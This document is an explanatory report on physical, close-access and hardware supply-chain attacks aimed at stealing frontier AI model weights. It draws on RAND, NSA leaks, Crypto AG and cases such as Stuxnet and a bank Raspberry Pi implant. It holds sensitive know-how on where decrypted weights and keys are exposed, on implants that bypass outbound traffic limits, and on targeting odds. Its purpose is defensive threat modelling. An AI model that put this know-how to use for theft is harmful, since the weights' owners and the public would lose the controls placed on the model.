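# Physical access and hardware supply-chain attacks in threat models for AI model weights

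## What is a physical or hardware attack on model weights, and what must it reach?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, over weeks or months of computation. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Thieves can try to steal them over a network. In a physical or hardware attack, the attacker enters the building where the model runs, handles a server, or alters equipment before the buyer installs it. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, may attract governments as well as criminals, and governments have agents, workshops and influence over suppliers that ordinary hackers lack.

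### Why a copy is enough

A language model turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer. Anyone who has the weights and knows the order of the operations (the architecture) has the model. Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also needs the architecture, but many employees know it, it takes up little space, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

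A developer cannot enforce its controls on a stolen copy of its model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, explains that a company can monitor requests to its own service but not to a copy running elsewhere, and that further training can remove any refusals the company trained into the model. No one can recall a copy, either. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

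### How large the weights are

The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters (roughly, individual weights), according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Outside estimates for particular closed models are disputed, but sizes are firmer for models that anyone can download. The *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the July 2026 model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision in training, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

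This large size helps the defender when weights must be stolen over a network. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limiting the rate of outbound traffic so that security systems could detect a theft in progress by its unusual bandwidth use and block it. RAND gives the example of a weight server that returns at most 400 kilobytes of output an hour. At that rate, Kimi K3's files would take more than 400 years to transfer. RAND also advises a wide margin, because a thief might settle for a compressed version or a quarter of the weights.

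A person inside the building can bypass the rate limiter by plugging in a cable behind it. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1.56 terabytes.

### The parts of an AI server

Six parts of the machine recur in accounts of hardware attacks.

| Part | What it does | Its bearing on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (CPU) | Runs the operating system and the program that loads the model | Usually decrypts the weights and passes them on |
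| Memory modules | Hold the processor's working data, on small removable boards | Hold the weights, and often a key, during loading |
| Accelerator (usually a GPU) | Does the model's arithmetic, using fast memory of its own | Holds the weights for as long as the model runs |
| Network card | Connects the server to storage and to other servers | Brings the weights in and could send them out |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off | Offers control from beneath the operating system |
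| Firmware | Runs inside the chips of all these parts, before and beneath the operating system | Can carry hidden code that survives a reinstallation of the system |

Two connections matter as well. PCIe links the processor to the accelerators, and NVLink, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, links accelerators to one another.

### Following one copy

A developer has many copies of a model's weights. RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's own premises. There are also backups, forgotten research copies, and checkpoints, the snapshots that let a long training run resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards cover them poorly.

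A copy of the weights that will answer customers' requests starts as an encrypted file on storage drives. Operators commonly encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, held separately in a key management system (KMS), a service that stores keys and uses them on behalf of authorized programs. When a server loads the model, it fetches the encrypted file over the data center's network. If the operator has followed this practice, a thief who pulls a drive or taps a network cable at this stage gets data they can't read.

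The weights must then be decrypted, because the model's calculations use their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this scale. The loading program therefore obtains the key, decrypts the weights in the server's memory, and sends them over PCIe to the accelerators. On an ordinary server, anyone who can read the memory modules or the PCIe connection at that moment can read the weights.

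Confidential computing narrows the gap by using hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated while a processor uses it, inside an enclave that even the operating system cannot read. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave must first send the KMS an attestation, which is a signed statement identifying its hardware and software. The KMS checks the attestation and returns the key, encrypted so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

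The enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the accelerator. The accelerator copies the encrypted weights from a shared buffer and decrypts them in a protected region of its own memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes this sequence for NVIDIA's chips. Some timing and coordination signals remain exposed in the shared memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that transfers on Blackwell, a recent generation of those chips, pass through the buffer in pieces of about half a megabyte.

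Sources disagree on whether the weights are encrypted while they are in the accelerator's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts this memory and that the older H100 does not. However, no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so there was little chance to examine one. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in memory on both generations. The hardware controls which code may read them, but decrypting them at every access would slow the model too much. *CloakLM* has some stake in this claim because it proposes a fix for the gap, but it is the later account and gives a technical reason. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, also treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation and asks for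 tamper protection there.

A model of Kimi K3's size needs several accelerators at once. While the model answers requests, NVLink carries mostly intermediate results between them, but in some training arrangements it also carries the weights. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic. For the H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* describes the link as unprotected, while *CloakLM* describes it as encrypted.

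In its *Trust & Threat Model*, NVIDIA aims to keep the weights from anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or network, including the data center's own administrators. The protection NVIDIA describes excludes physical attacks and also side channels, which leak information through a device's physical behavior, such as its power use or radio emissions. Thiergart and colleagues count this exclusion among the gaps between commercial accelerators and what their standard requires.

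### Four points at which an attacker can touch the hardware

The last point of attack is the data center, once the equipment is installed and running. Attackers may get into the building by force, trickery or state power, then seize or remove what is there. In 2007, robbers broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. RAND records this as the site's fourth break-in in two years.

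Close access also happens after installation, but the owner keeps using the equipment. An attacker gets near it or touches it briefly, and leaves it apparently unchanged. At the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what a user types, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. They had to enter the building to do this, and many operations combine entry with close access. Others need no entry, because an employee carries the attacker's device inside or a receiver works through a wall.

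In an interdiction attack, the attacker intercepts equipment between the factory and the buyer, alters it and sends it on. In a 2010 internal newsletter that Edward Snowden later leaked, a manager at the US National Security Agency described colleagues doing this to servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets.

Tampering at the manufacturer or supplier comes earliest, before the hardware ships and can be intercepted. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought one manufacturer, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG, and gained access to the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades.

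An attacker who corrupts a supplier can reach all of its customers but may not know which unit will end up in a server that holds frontier weights. Interdiction targets a single buyer, and the attacker must know what that buyer has ordered and when the order ships.

### Taking the weights, a key or a foothold

An attacker who steals the hardware may still be unable to read the weights. Suppose thieves take a whole server. Any model files on its drives are encrypted, and its memory modules and accelerators lose their contents soon after the power goes off. Freezing memory chips slows that loss, and RAND lists attacks that use this method to recover encryption keys, but the thieves would have to come prepared for it. Direct theft therefore works best when the weights are stored in readable form, as in an unencrypted checkpoint or a backup that the security team has forgotten. Otherwise, the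 attacker must copy terabytes from a running machine.

An encryption key is much easier to carry than the weights it protects. RAND recommends at least 256-bit encryption for stored weights in all but the lowest of its five grades of defense. A key of that length takes up 32 bytes, and Kimi K3's files are nearly fifty billion times larger. RAND reports that many specialists consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel because the channel is too slow, but a key is small enough to leak this way. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but operators may guard it less closely because it is useless without the key.

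An attacker can also use other secrets to decrypt the weights. A KMS lets anyone its policy permits use the key without knowing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy to give himself permission to decrypt them. Another such secret is the private key that the hardware uses to sign its attestations. Someone who extracts it from a chip could forge a statement that his own machine is a genuine enclave running approved software, and a KMS that accepts the statement would release the key to the weights.

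To gain a foothold, an attacker secretly adds hardware or code, called an implant, to a device and takes nothing at first. RAND argues that encryption alone cannot stop an intruder with physical access, because an implant can capture a password when a legitimate user types it or read the data once that user has unlocked it. Some of these tools are inexpensive. RAND priced a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control at $180. Inside a data center, the baseboard management controller (BMC) is an attractive place for a foothold because it belongs to the management layer, where the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise can spread across a whole cluster. The attacker must still get the weights out, and if he does so over the network, he faces the same traffic limits as any other hacker.

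A weight-theft catalog, such as RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, describes the distinct routes an attacker can take toward the weights, often with a feasibility rating for each. Security teams can also use two general tools to describe intrusions. They can use the cyber kill chain, from the defense company Lockheed Martin, to follow a single intrusion from stage to stage, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog from the US nonprofit MITRE, to name and compare attackers' techniques.

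## Which break-ins and close-access operations are on record?

There is no publicly documented case of anyone stealing AI model weights by physical means. RAND counts the Meta and Mistral models as leaks and connects neither to a break-in. Appendix A of its report collects real examples of the attack vectors, but the main physical cases there involve other targets, namely a uranium enrichment plant, a bank, a company that houses other firms' servers, and data centers in Myanmar.

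The public record is also incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ordinary crime is better documented. Almost 12 percent of the more than 20,000 data breaches in a public US database had a physical element, though RAND cautions that the database may define the term differently.

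| Case | How the attackers got access | What came of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, London, 2004 | A security supervisor let them in | Stolen passwords, failed transfers | Strong: convictions and forensic evidence |
| Anti-doping officials, Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, 2016 | Russian officers broke into Wi-Fi networks nearby | Stolen logins and medical data | Fairly strong: a US indictment and captured equipment |
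| OPCW, The Hague, 2018 | Russian officers parked next door with Wi-Fi equipment | Dutch agents stopped them | Strong: caught in the act |
| Indonesian bank, 2024 | Someone plugged a small computer into the network | Months of access, no fraud completed | Good, but from one security company |
| C I Host, Chicago, 2005–2007 | Robbers cut through walls and attacked staff | Stolen servers | Strong: police reports |
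| Natanz, Iran, about 2007 | An insider reportedly carried in malware | Damaged machinery | Strong for the damage, weak for the delivery |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Soldiers forced their way in | Cut internet cables | Good: witnesses and photographs |

### Theft of data

RAND's version of the Sumitomo Mitsui case, in which the attackers posed as janitors, is based on a news report from April 2005, early in the police investigation. Warren and Streeter (2005), in *Mission Impossible at the Sumitomo Bank*, relayed a claim that cleaning staff had fitted hardware bugs to the keyboard sockets at the back of the bank's computers. After the convictions, The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009) corrected that story, using an interview with the detective who led the inquiry. A security supervisor had repeatedly let two hackers into the office in September 2004. When other workers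 challenged him, he said the men had come for a card game. Someone had also turned down the sensitivity of the security cameras so that they did not record activity on the trading floor.

The hackers recorded keystrokes with commercial software and used no special hardware. Parents use this type of product to watch their children, so virus scanners ignored it, and investigators found no network traffic from it that might have given it away. The hackers collected Swift logins from two machines, one belonging to an ordinary user and the other to a supervisor who could authorize payments. Banks use Swift to send each other payment instructions. The gang then tried to send £229 million to accounts abroad, but failed. The Register attributes the failure to errors in one field of the transfer form, while The Independent, reporting the prosecution's opening speech, attributes it to a mistyped password.

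This correction matters for defense because a guard who checked every keyboard cable for bugs would have found nothing. The man in charge of security was part of the plot, and the hackers needed very little data. In an AI company's office, the equivalent target would be the login of an administrator who controls the encryption keys.

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* summarizes an indictment alleging that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, first tried to hack their targets remotely. Prosecutors allege that when this failed, or when the captured accounts could not open the files the GRU wanted, it turned to close access and sent a team to wherever the targets were.

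Two officers flew to Rio de Janeiro in 2016 and targeted the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials were using around the Olympics. They captured an Olympic official's login, which gave access to an account in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database containing medical information. In September they went to Lausanne, where the agency was holding a conference. They broke into the Wi-Fi at a conference hotel and used it to get into a senior Canadian anti-doping official's laptop. Colleagues then used that official's credentials to enter the Canadian agency's network remotely.

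Both officers were also on the four-man team that traveled to The Hague in April 2018 on diplomatic passports. The team targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was testing the nerve agent used against a former Russian officer in England. According to The Irish Times' *Netherlands ‘foils Russian cyber attack’ on chemical weapons watchdog*, they parked a rented car at the hotel next door, with hacking equipment in the trunk and its antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when Dutch agents intervened. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* dates the intervention to April 13.

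The indictment is only an accusation, but the equipment the team left behind supports it. Data from at least one device showed that it had connected to the Canadian official's hotel network in Lausanne on the dates of that break-in, and to a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. No one is known to have noticed the Lausanne operation at the time, and it came to light partly because the team reused the device, which a more careful team might not have done.

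None of these operations required entering a guarded building. They reached laptops and logins, which would put an AI developer's weights at risk only if a stolen login could give access to the weights or help the attacker get closer to them.

The Indonesian case did require physical access to the network. *UNC2891* (2025), by the security company Group-IB, describes how a bank's security team found a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, connected to a network switch behind a cash machine. UNC2891 is the label for the criminal group that Group-IB holds responsible. The device had a 4G modem, so the group could control it over the mobile phone network without passing through the bank's firewall.

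The device first tried to connect to the bank's systems on February 4, 2024, and the intruders were still active in June. They used the device to reach a network monitoring server connected to almost every other server in the data center. They also took over a mail server with its own internet connection, which Group-IB found let them keep their access even after the bank had discovered and removed the device. They were trying to install software that would approve fraudulent cash withdrawals, but the defenders disrupted the operation first.

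Group-IB calls the planted device unprecedented, although thieves had put similar devices in Eastern European banks in 2017 and 2018, in the DarkVishnya attacks. It is unclear how much the device added to the intruders' access. Group-IB had investigated the same bank in 2022 and found more than 30 compromised systems, with traces going back to 2017. The intruders may have planted the computer to get back in after the cleanup, or they may have kept some access throughout. Group-IB could not establish how they got the device into the bank, and outsiders cannot check the account because Group-IB does not name the bank.

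The modem matters most for weight theft because it lets an intruder send data out without passing through the defender's limits on outbound traffic. At 10 megabits per second, a modest upload speed, such a device would need about two weeks to send the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, and the device in the bank went unnoticed for at least four months. The thief would still need a phone signal inside the data center. They would also need a connection to a machine that holds the weights in readable form, which a cash machine's network switch does not provide.

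### Theft of equipment

In *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*, the article RAND cites, Goodin (2007) reported at least four burglaries or robberies since August 2005 at a Chicago site of C I Host, which rented out space for customers' servers. In September 2005 intruders came through a hole in a wall. A year later a robber held a gun to an employee's head, and the employee was blindfolded and bound with tape. On October 2, 2007, at least two masked robbers cut through reinforced walls with a power saw, shocked the night manager (a guard, according to RAND) repeatedly with a Taser and beat him. The police said the robbers took at least 20 servers.

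C I Host advertised round-the-clock cameras, biometric locks and double-locking entrance doors at the site. The robbers avoided the doors and may have known where to cut. In *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007), the company's lawyer says the robbers were probably familiar with the building's layout and the company's operations. Miller values the lost servers at $15,000, but Goodin attributes that figure to a single customer, so the total was probably higher.

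Some former customers told Goodin that they had lost sensitive data in the break-ins as well as hardware. Nothing in the article suggests that the robbers wanted the data or used it, but an owner can't assume that thieves will ignore it. C I Host took several days to admit the 2007 robbery, and its support staff told at least one customer that a router had failed. A developer that rents space in someone else's data center could face the same delay before learning that it needs to cancel every key and password on the stolen machines.

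AI hardware is now worth far more than those servers, and in 2026 thieves in the United States have targeted it in transit. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses at hundreds of millions of dollars and says that thieves break into accounts, fake GPS signals and send the hardware to China. *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (TechSpot, 2026) says that some gangs staged crashes to stop trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California. In November, *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026) described the hijacking of a single load of chips in California.

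These thefts cost money and delay construction, but they do not expose model weights, because new accelerators contain none. They suggest that criminals can find out which trucks carry AI equipment, which attackers would also need to know for interdiction. Retired equipment poses a greater risk to data. RAND notes that drives discarded without being wiped or destroyed give an attacker an easy opportunity with little risk of arrest.

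### Sabotage

Stuxnet is the most famous case on RAND's list and has the weakest evidence on how the attackers got in. The malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged hundreds of machines in Iran's nuclear program. The control systems at the Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the malware needed some other way in.

RAND relies on a 2019 Yahoo News article by Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk. SC Media's summary of the article, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*, says that Dutch intelligence recruited an Iranian engineer, who first supplied information that helped the developers target the plant's systems. He later got in by posing as a mechanic, then either loaded the malware from a USB drive himself or infected the equipment of an engineer who worked there. The Times of Israel notes that the story came from four intelligence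 sources.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a different account. It says the man was a Dutch engineer working for a transport company in Dubai, and that he brought in the malware on a water pump he installed at Natanz. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, Ralph Langner, who had analyzed Stuxnet in depth, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the operation, would not confirm the pump story because it is still classified. SecurityWeek concludes that the attackers may have used either method or both.

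The two accounts agree that Dutch intelligence recruited someone who could get inside the plant, but they are not independent. Modderkolk co-wrote the 2019 article, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* names him as the author of the 2024 one. It is reasonable to believe that a person helped to carry Stuxnet into the plant, but the mechanic with the USB drive is one unconfirmed version of how it happened.

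There is better evidence that malware can cross into isolated networks on USB devices. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that did this over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Such malware can also carry data out, usually on USB drives. Stuxnet was easier than stealing model weights in one respect, because its operators had to get a small program in to do damage, while a thief has to get terabytes out.

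On February 1, 2021, the day of the coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country to shut down the network by cutting internet cables. RAND takes the case from Reuters, whose reporters saw photographs of severed cables from employees at three firms. At one data center where the staff resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors, according to a person briefed on the events. According to a report in The Japan Times (2021), based on an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events, soldiers cut wires without knowing what they were. Most connections came back within hours.

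Neither account mentions stolen data. RAND uses the raids as an example of military takeover, and they show that locked doors do little to stop an army, but not that soldiers can get secrets out of a server. To copy weights from a running machine, the attackers would need specialists and uninterrupted power, and they could easily ruin their chance by cutting cables at random. They could, however, force the staff to help.

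### When the attacker governs the country

Months before the coup in Myanmar, officials ordered telecom and internet companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls, read messages and track users without the companies' help. The order came through a civilian ministry, but an executive told Reuters that the firms knew the army would have control and that they could not refuse. Not every company installed the full system, but two sources said that the military and intelligence agencies were intercepting some calls. After the coup, executives who objected to the army's orders risked losing their companies' licenses.

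So the same government used legal orders to get data and armed men to cut connections. A state that wants model weights from a data center on its own territory could start with a legal order, then threaten the operator's license, and send soldiers only if both failed. At each step it could demand help from employees who already have access. Encryption gives little protection if the people who control the keys must obey.

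Democracies also compel access, usually under legal limits. RAND's example is Carnivore, a system the FBI used with court authorization to monitor internet traffic in the late 1990s and early 2000s. States have particular power at their borders. US border officers detained a NASA engineer returning from Chile and pressed him to let them search his work phone. In another case RAND lists, news outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during an official trip to China in late 2007.

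RAND's analysis mostly leaves out the host state. It assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights in secret, though RAND warns that a company will have a significantly harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. RAND expects a military takeover to bring enormous costs and probably retaliation, which strongly deters a state from raiding another country's data center. The host state is harder to defend against partly because it has much less to fear when it raids a building in its own capital. It also has no need to hurry or hide.

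The security of each copy of the weights therefore depends on the government of the place where it is stored. An American developer that runs its model in a data center abroad must consider the authorities there as well as those at home, even if the servers, locks and encryption are the same in both places.

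## How is hardware intercepted and altered on its way to the buyer?

The best-documented interdiction program belongs to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from leaked papers more than a decade old. The servers they describe are obsolete, but many people still handle new servers on the way to the buyer.

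### The NSA's interceptions

The NSA newsletter article that Snowden leaked, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes the method (SIGINT is signals intelligence). The journalist Glenn Greenwald published a redacted version alongside a book in May 2014.

An operation starts when the NSA learns that a target has ordered servers or routers and finds out how they will travel. With help from other intelligence agencies, it diverts the shipment to a secret workshop, which it calls a load station. Staff carefully open the boxes, install an implant called a beacon, repack the equipment and send it on to the original address. After the buyer installs the equipment, the beacon contacts computers that the NSA secretly controls, and the agency's hackers use the device to explore the network around it.

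According to a fuller version of the article, published in 2015, the NSA knew that one shipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company for its internet backbone. Several months passed before a beacon made contact. The hackers then discovered that the country's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone, and began collecting records of who called whom and from where. The NSA had not known about this connection when it altered the equipment. A thief after model weights could likewise alter a server without knowing what it will do, as long as it gives useful access.

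An interception can take a lot of preparation. The Intercept's *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019) reproduces a slide about another operation, which targeted equipment for a classified internet phone network. Analysts found detailed plans for the network, identified the order and tracked it to a vendor in China. They arranged for the NSA's hackers to target key support staff. They used computers they had already broken into to obtain documents that their partners needed to copy the original packing. A team overseas then intercepted the shipment.

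The physical attack depended on remote hacking, and a buyer who checked the box for signs of tampering would have been examining a copy made with information from that hacking. An AI developer may therefore need to protect its purchasing department's email nearly as well as its loading dock.

These accounts, written by NSA staff about their own successes, are good evidence that the program existed and worked at least twice, but they give no failure rate. The 2010 article ranks such operations among the most productive run by Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of the leaked papers, concludes that supply-chain attacks nevertheless seem rare compared with phishing and other hacking over the internet. According to a 2007 presentation, the NSA used supply-chain attacks to reach "isolated or complex networks", which would describe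 a well-defended AI cluster.

### What the leaked catalog adds

In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of an NSA catalog of spying tools from 2008 and 2009. The leaker is unknown but was probably not Snowden. The tools were priced from $0 to $250,000 each.

The catalog adds technical detail that the 2010 article lacks. *IRONCHEF* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the entry for a tool that fits one model of HP server. Staff install the tool through interdiction, and it has three parts: a spying program, altered startup firmware, and a hardware implant with a two-way radio. If the owner finds and deletes the spying program, the NSA can use the other two parts to get back into the machine, work out why the program disappeared, and reinstall it from a listening post.

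Like the 4G modem in the Indonesian bank, the radio lets the attacker bypass the owner's network, and even a slow link could carry an encryption key.

Attackers can sometimes alter firmware without intercepting the hardware. *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces another entry, which describes altered firmware for four models of Dell server. The NSA could install it either by interdiction or by remote access, so an owner who discovers altered firmware can't conclude that anyone intercepted the server.

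The catalog lists what the NSA could install, but not how often it did so. The Dell entry gives the exact firmware versions its implant worked on, which suggests that an attacker must prepare an implant to fit the target's order. This preparation is more worthwhile against AI data centers because they buy thousands of identical machines, and one design can work on many of them.

### Cisco's response

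Photographs published with the 2010 article reportedly showed NSA staff working on routers from the American company Cisco. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on May 15, 2014, to complain. Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, quotes his statement that customers trust Cisco to deliver sound products "to their doorsteps". Chambers asked for rules of conduct for governments and warned that the allegations, if true, would hurt sales of all American networking technology.

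The next day, Cisco published *Customer Recommendations*, a notice in which it denies working with any government to weaken its products. Cisco had reviewed the leaked article and found no new security flaws, and no details of particular Cisco products or of how the NSA altered them. It advised customers to tighten network settings and watch for unexpected traffic. This advice makes sense against a beacon, which has to make contact eventually, but less so against an implant with a radio.

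By March 2015 Cisco was also trying to hide its buyers. According to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), its security chief, John Stewart, said it shipped equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected with them. He said an agency that could not tell where a router was going would "have to target all of them". Some customers drove to a distributor to collect the hardware themselves.

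A false address defeats a spy who relies on shipping labels, but it is much less effective against one who can read the buyer's email, as the NSA's analysts apparently could in the phone network case. Stewart himself said that nothing could guarantee protection.

Cisco had also examined some of its routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart conceded that the company did not know what to look for. The hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick told The Intercept that a server has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. He said that to be sure a server is clean, an inspector would have to take it apart destructively and compare it with a known good example, which is very hard to define.

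In a secret 2009 report, US intelligence agencies admitted that they too lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain tampering reliably. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Controlling the supplier instead

An intelligence service that controls a manufacturer can alter its hardware without intercepting it. The clearest example is Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) dates the secret agreement between the CIA and West German intelligence to 1970. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based on the CIA's classified history, describes how the two agencies influenced hiring, designed the technology, sabotaged the encryption and chose which countries to sell to.

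More than 120 countries bought from the company. At times, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines. The Germans left in the early 1990s because they feared exposure, but the CIA carried on until 2018. The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation, since US and German officials did not dispute the documents, and a Swiss parliamentary committee examined the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic.

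Controlling Crypto AG did not give the CIA access to everyone. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss committee GPDel, also assumes that the company never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The committee thought it important that Swiss officials could check the machines' security and even influence their design, which was possible only with a supplier that developed and built its products in Switzerland. Most AI developers have no comparable access to the factories that make their servers.

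| | Interdiction | Control of a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One buyer's shipment | Potentially every customer |
| What the attacker must know | What the buyer ordered and how it will travel | Which products the targets are likely to buy |
| Time needed | Long enough to open and repack a shipment | Years, with continuing secrecy inside the company |
| Cost of discovery | One operation, and a warning to similar buyers | Suspicion of the supplier's whole product line |

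Some operations fall between the two. According to an internal US intelligence page described by The Intercept, French intelligence began supplying computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and two years later could read everything on them. The page attributes this to one source with indirect access, so the evidence is thin. It also says that by 2005 German intelligence had set up front companies to get into the supply chain for computer components.

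Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that factory tampering is very risky for the attacker and that safer methods usually exist. She was commenting on the disputed 2018 reports of spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Crypto AG's owners reduced that risk by weakening the design, so customers had no added part to find. In AI hardware, the closest equivalent would be a chip or firmware maker that deliberately weakened its encryption or attestation.

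### Who holds an AI server before it is switched on

An AI server passes through more companies than a cipher machine did. NVIDIA, for example, designs accelerators, but other companies make them. The usual route looks like this.

| Step | What happens | Who typically has custody |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | A factory builds the accelerator's circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
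| Packaging | Workers join the chip to stacks of fast memory and test the result | TSMC, or a packaging company such as Amkor or SPIL |
| Board assembly | A manufacturer mounts accelerators, controllers and many smaller parts on circuit boards | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron |
| Server and rack integration | An integrator adds processors, drives, network cards and cables, loads firmware and tests the machine | Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro |
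| Freight | Carriers move the servers or finished racks, often across borders | Freight companies, warehouses and, at borders, customs officers |
| Installation | Technicians unpack, connect and configure the equipment | The data center operator, its contractors and sometimes the supplier's staff |

Some of this work is moving to the United States. In April 2025 NVIDIA announced plans to make chips with TSMC in Arizona and assemble AI supercomputers with Foxconn and Wistron in Texas. A shorter route crosses fewer borders but still involves several companies. Memory, network cards, power supplies and BMC chips also come from suppliers with their own supply chains.

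An attacker at the chip factory usually can't tell which accelerators will run a particular developer's model. The destination becomes clearer at integration, where the manufacturer often builds racks to a named customer's order, and it is known from then on. A government with power over a port or airport is well placed to intercept hardware during shipping, because customs officers can hold a shipment without explaining why. At installation, the last stage, a contractor with a legitimate reason to open the rack can alter it.

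Hardware can also change hands after installation, when the owner sends a faulty part away for repair or accepts a replacement. These shipments are smaller than the original delivery, and the attacker may already know which machine they are for.

### Finding a server that will hold the weights

Buying many similar servers gives the buyer some protection, because an attacker can't easily tell which ones will handle the model's weights. A data center may receive thousands of them, and the operator may not decide until later which will train the model, serve it to customers or do unrelated work. Cloud providers also move work between machines.

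An attacker who doesn't know which servers will receive the weights can alter several and needs only one of them to receive the weights. Suppose a fraction *p* of the servers at a site will load the weights at some point, and the attacker alters *k* of the site's servers at random. The chance that at least one altered server receives the weights is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Altering 20 servers gives the attacker an 88 percent chance if one server in ten loads the weights, and an 18 percent chance if one in a hundred does.

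This calculation favors the attacker in some respects. It assumes that every implant works and goes unnoticed, though each additional implant gives the owner another chance to find one. A server may also hold only part of a large model, and confidential computing may prevent an implant from reading that part. But a server that never loads the weights may still offer a way into one that does, as the Syrian backbone gave access to the phone network.

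Popular models run on many servers, which raises *p*. Developers and cloud companies also announce large purchases and new sites, sometimes months before the equipment arrives. The cargo thefts of 2026 suggest that shipments are not hard to find.

The number of machines is a modest obstacle for a capable state, especially if a site mainly serves one developer. Ordering through intermediaries and assigning servers at random after delivery would make targeting harder, but neither helps if every server in the batch carries the same altered firmware.

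### Trackers and location checks

Governments also have reasons other than stealing weights to track AI hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted to China. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, including people in the server trade, who said that the trackers were usually in the packaging but that in one 2024 case some were inside the servers.

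If the account is right, someone put unauthorized trackers into sealed commercial equipment without telling the buyer. A tracker reports where a box is and does not read the data on a server, but an intelligence service would need the same access to add an implant. It would also have to make the implant work with the server and get it through inspection undetected.

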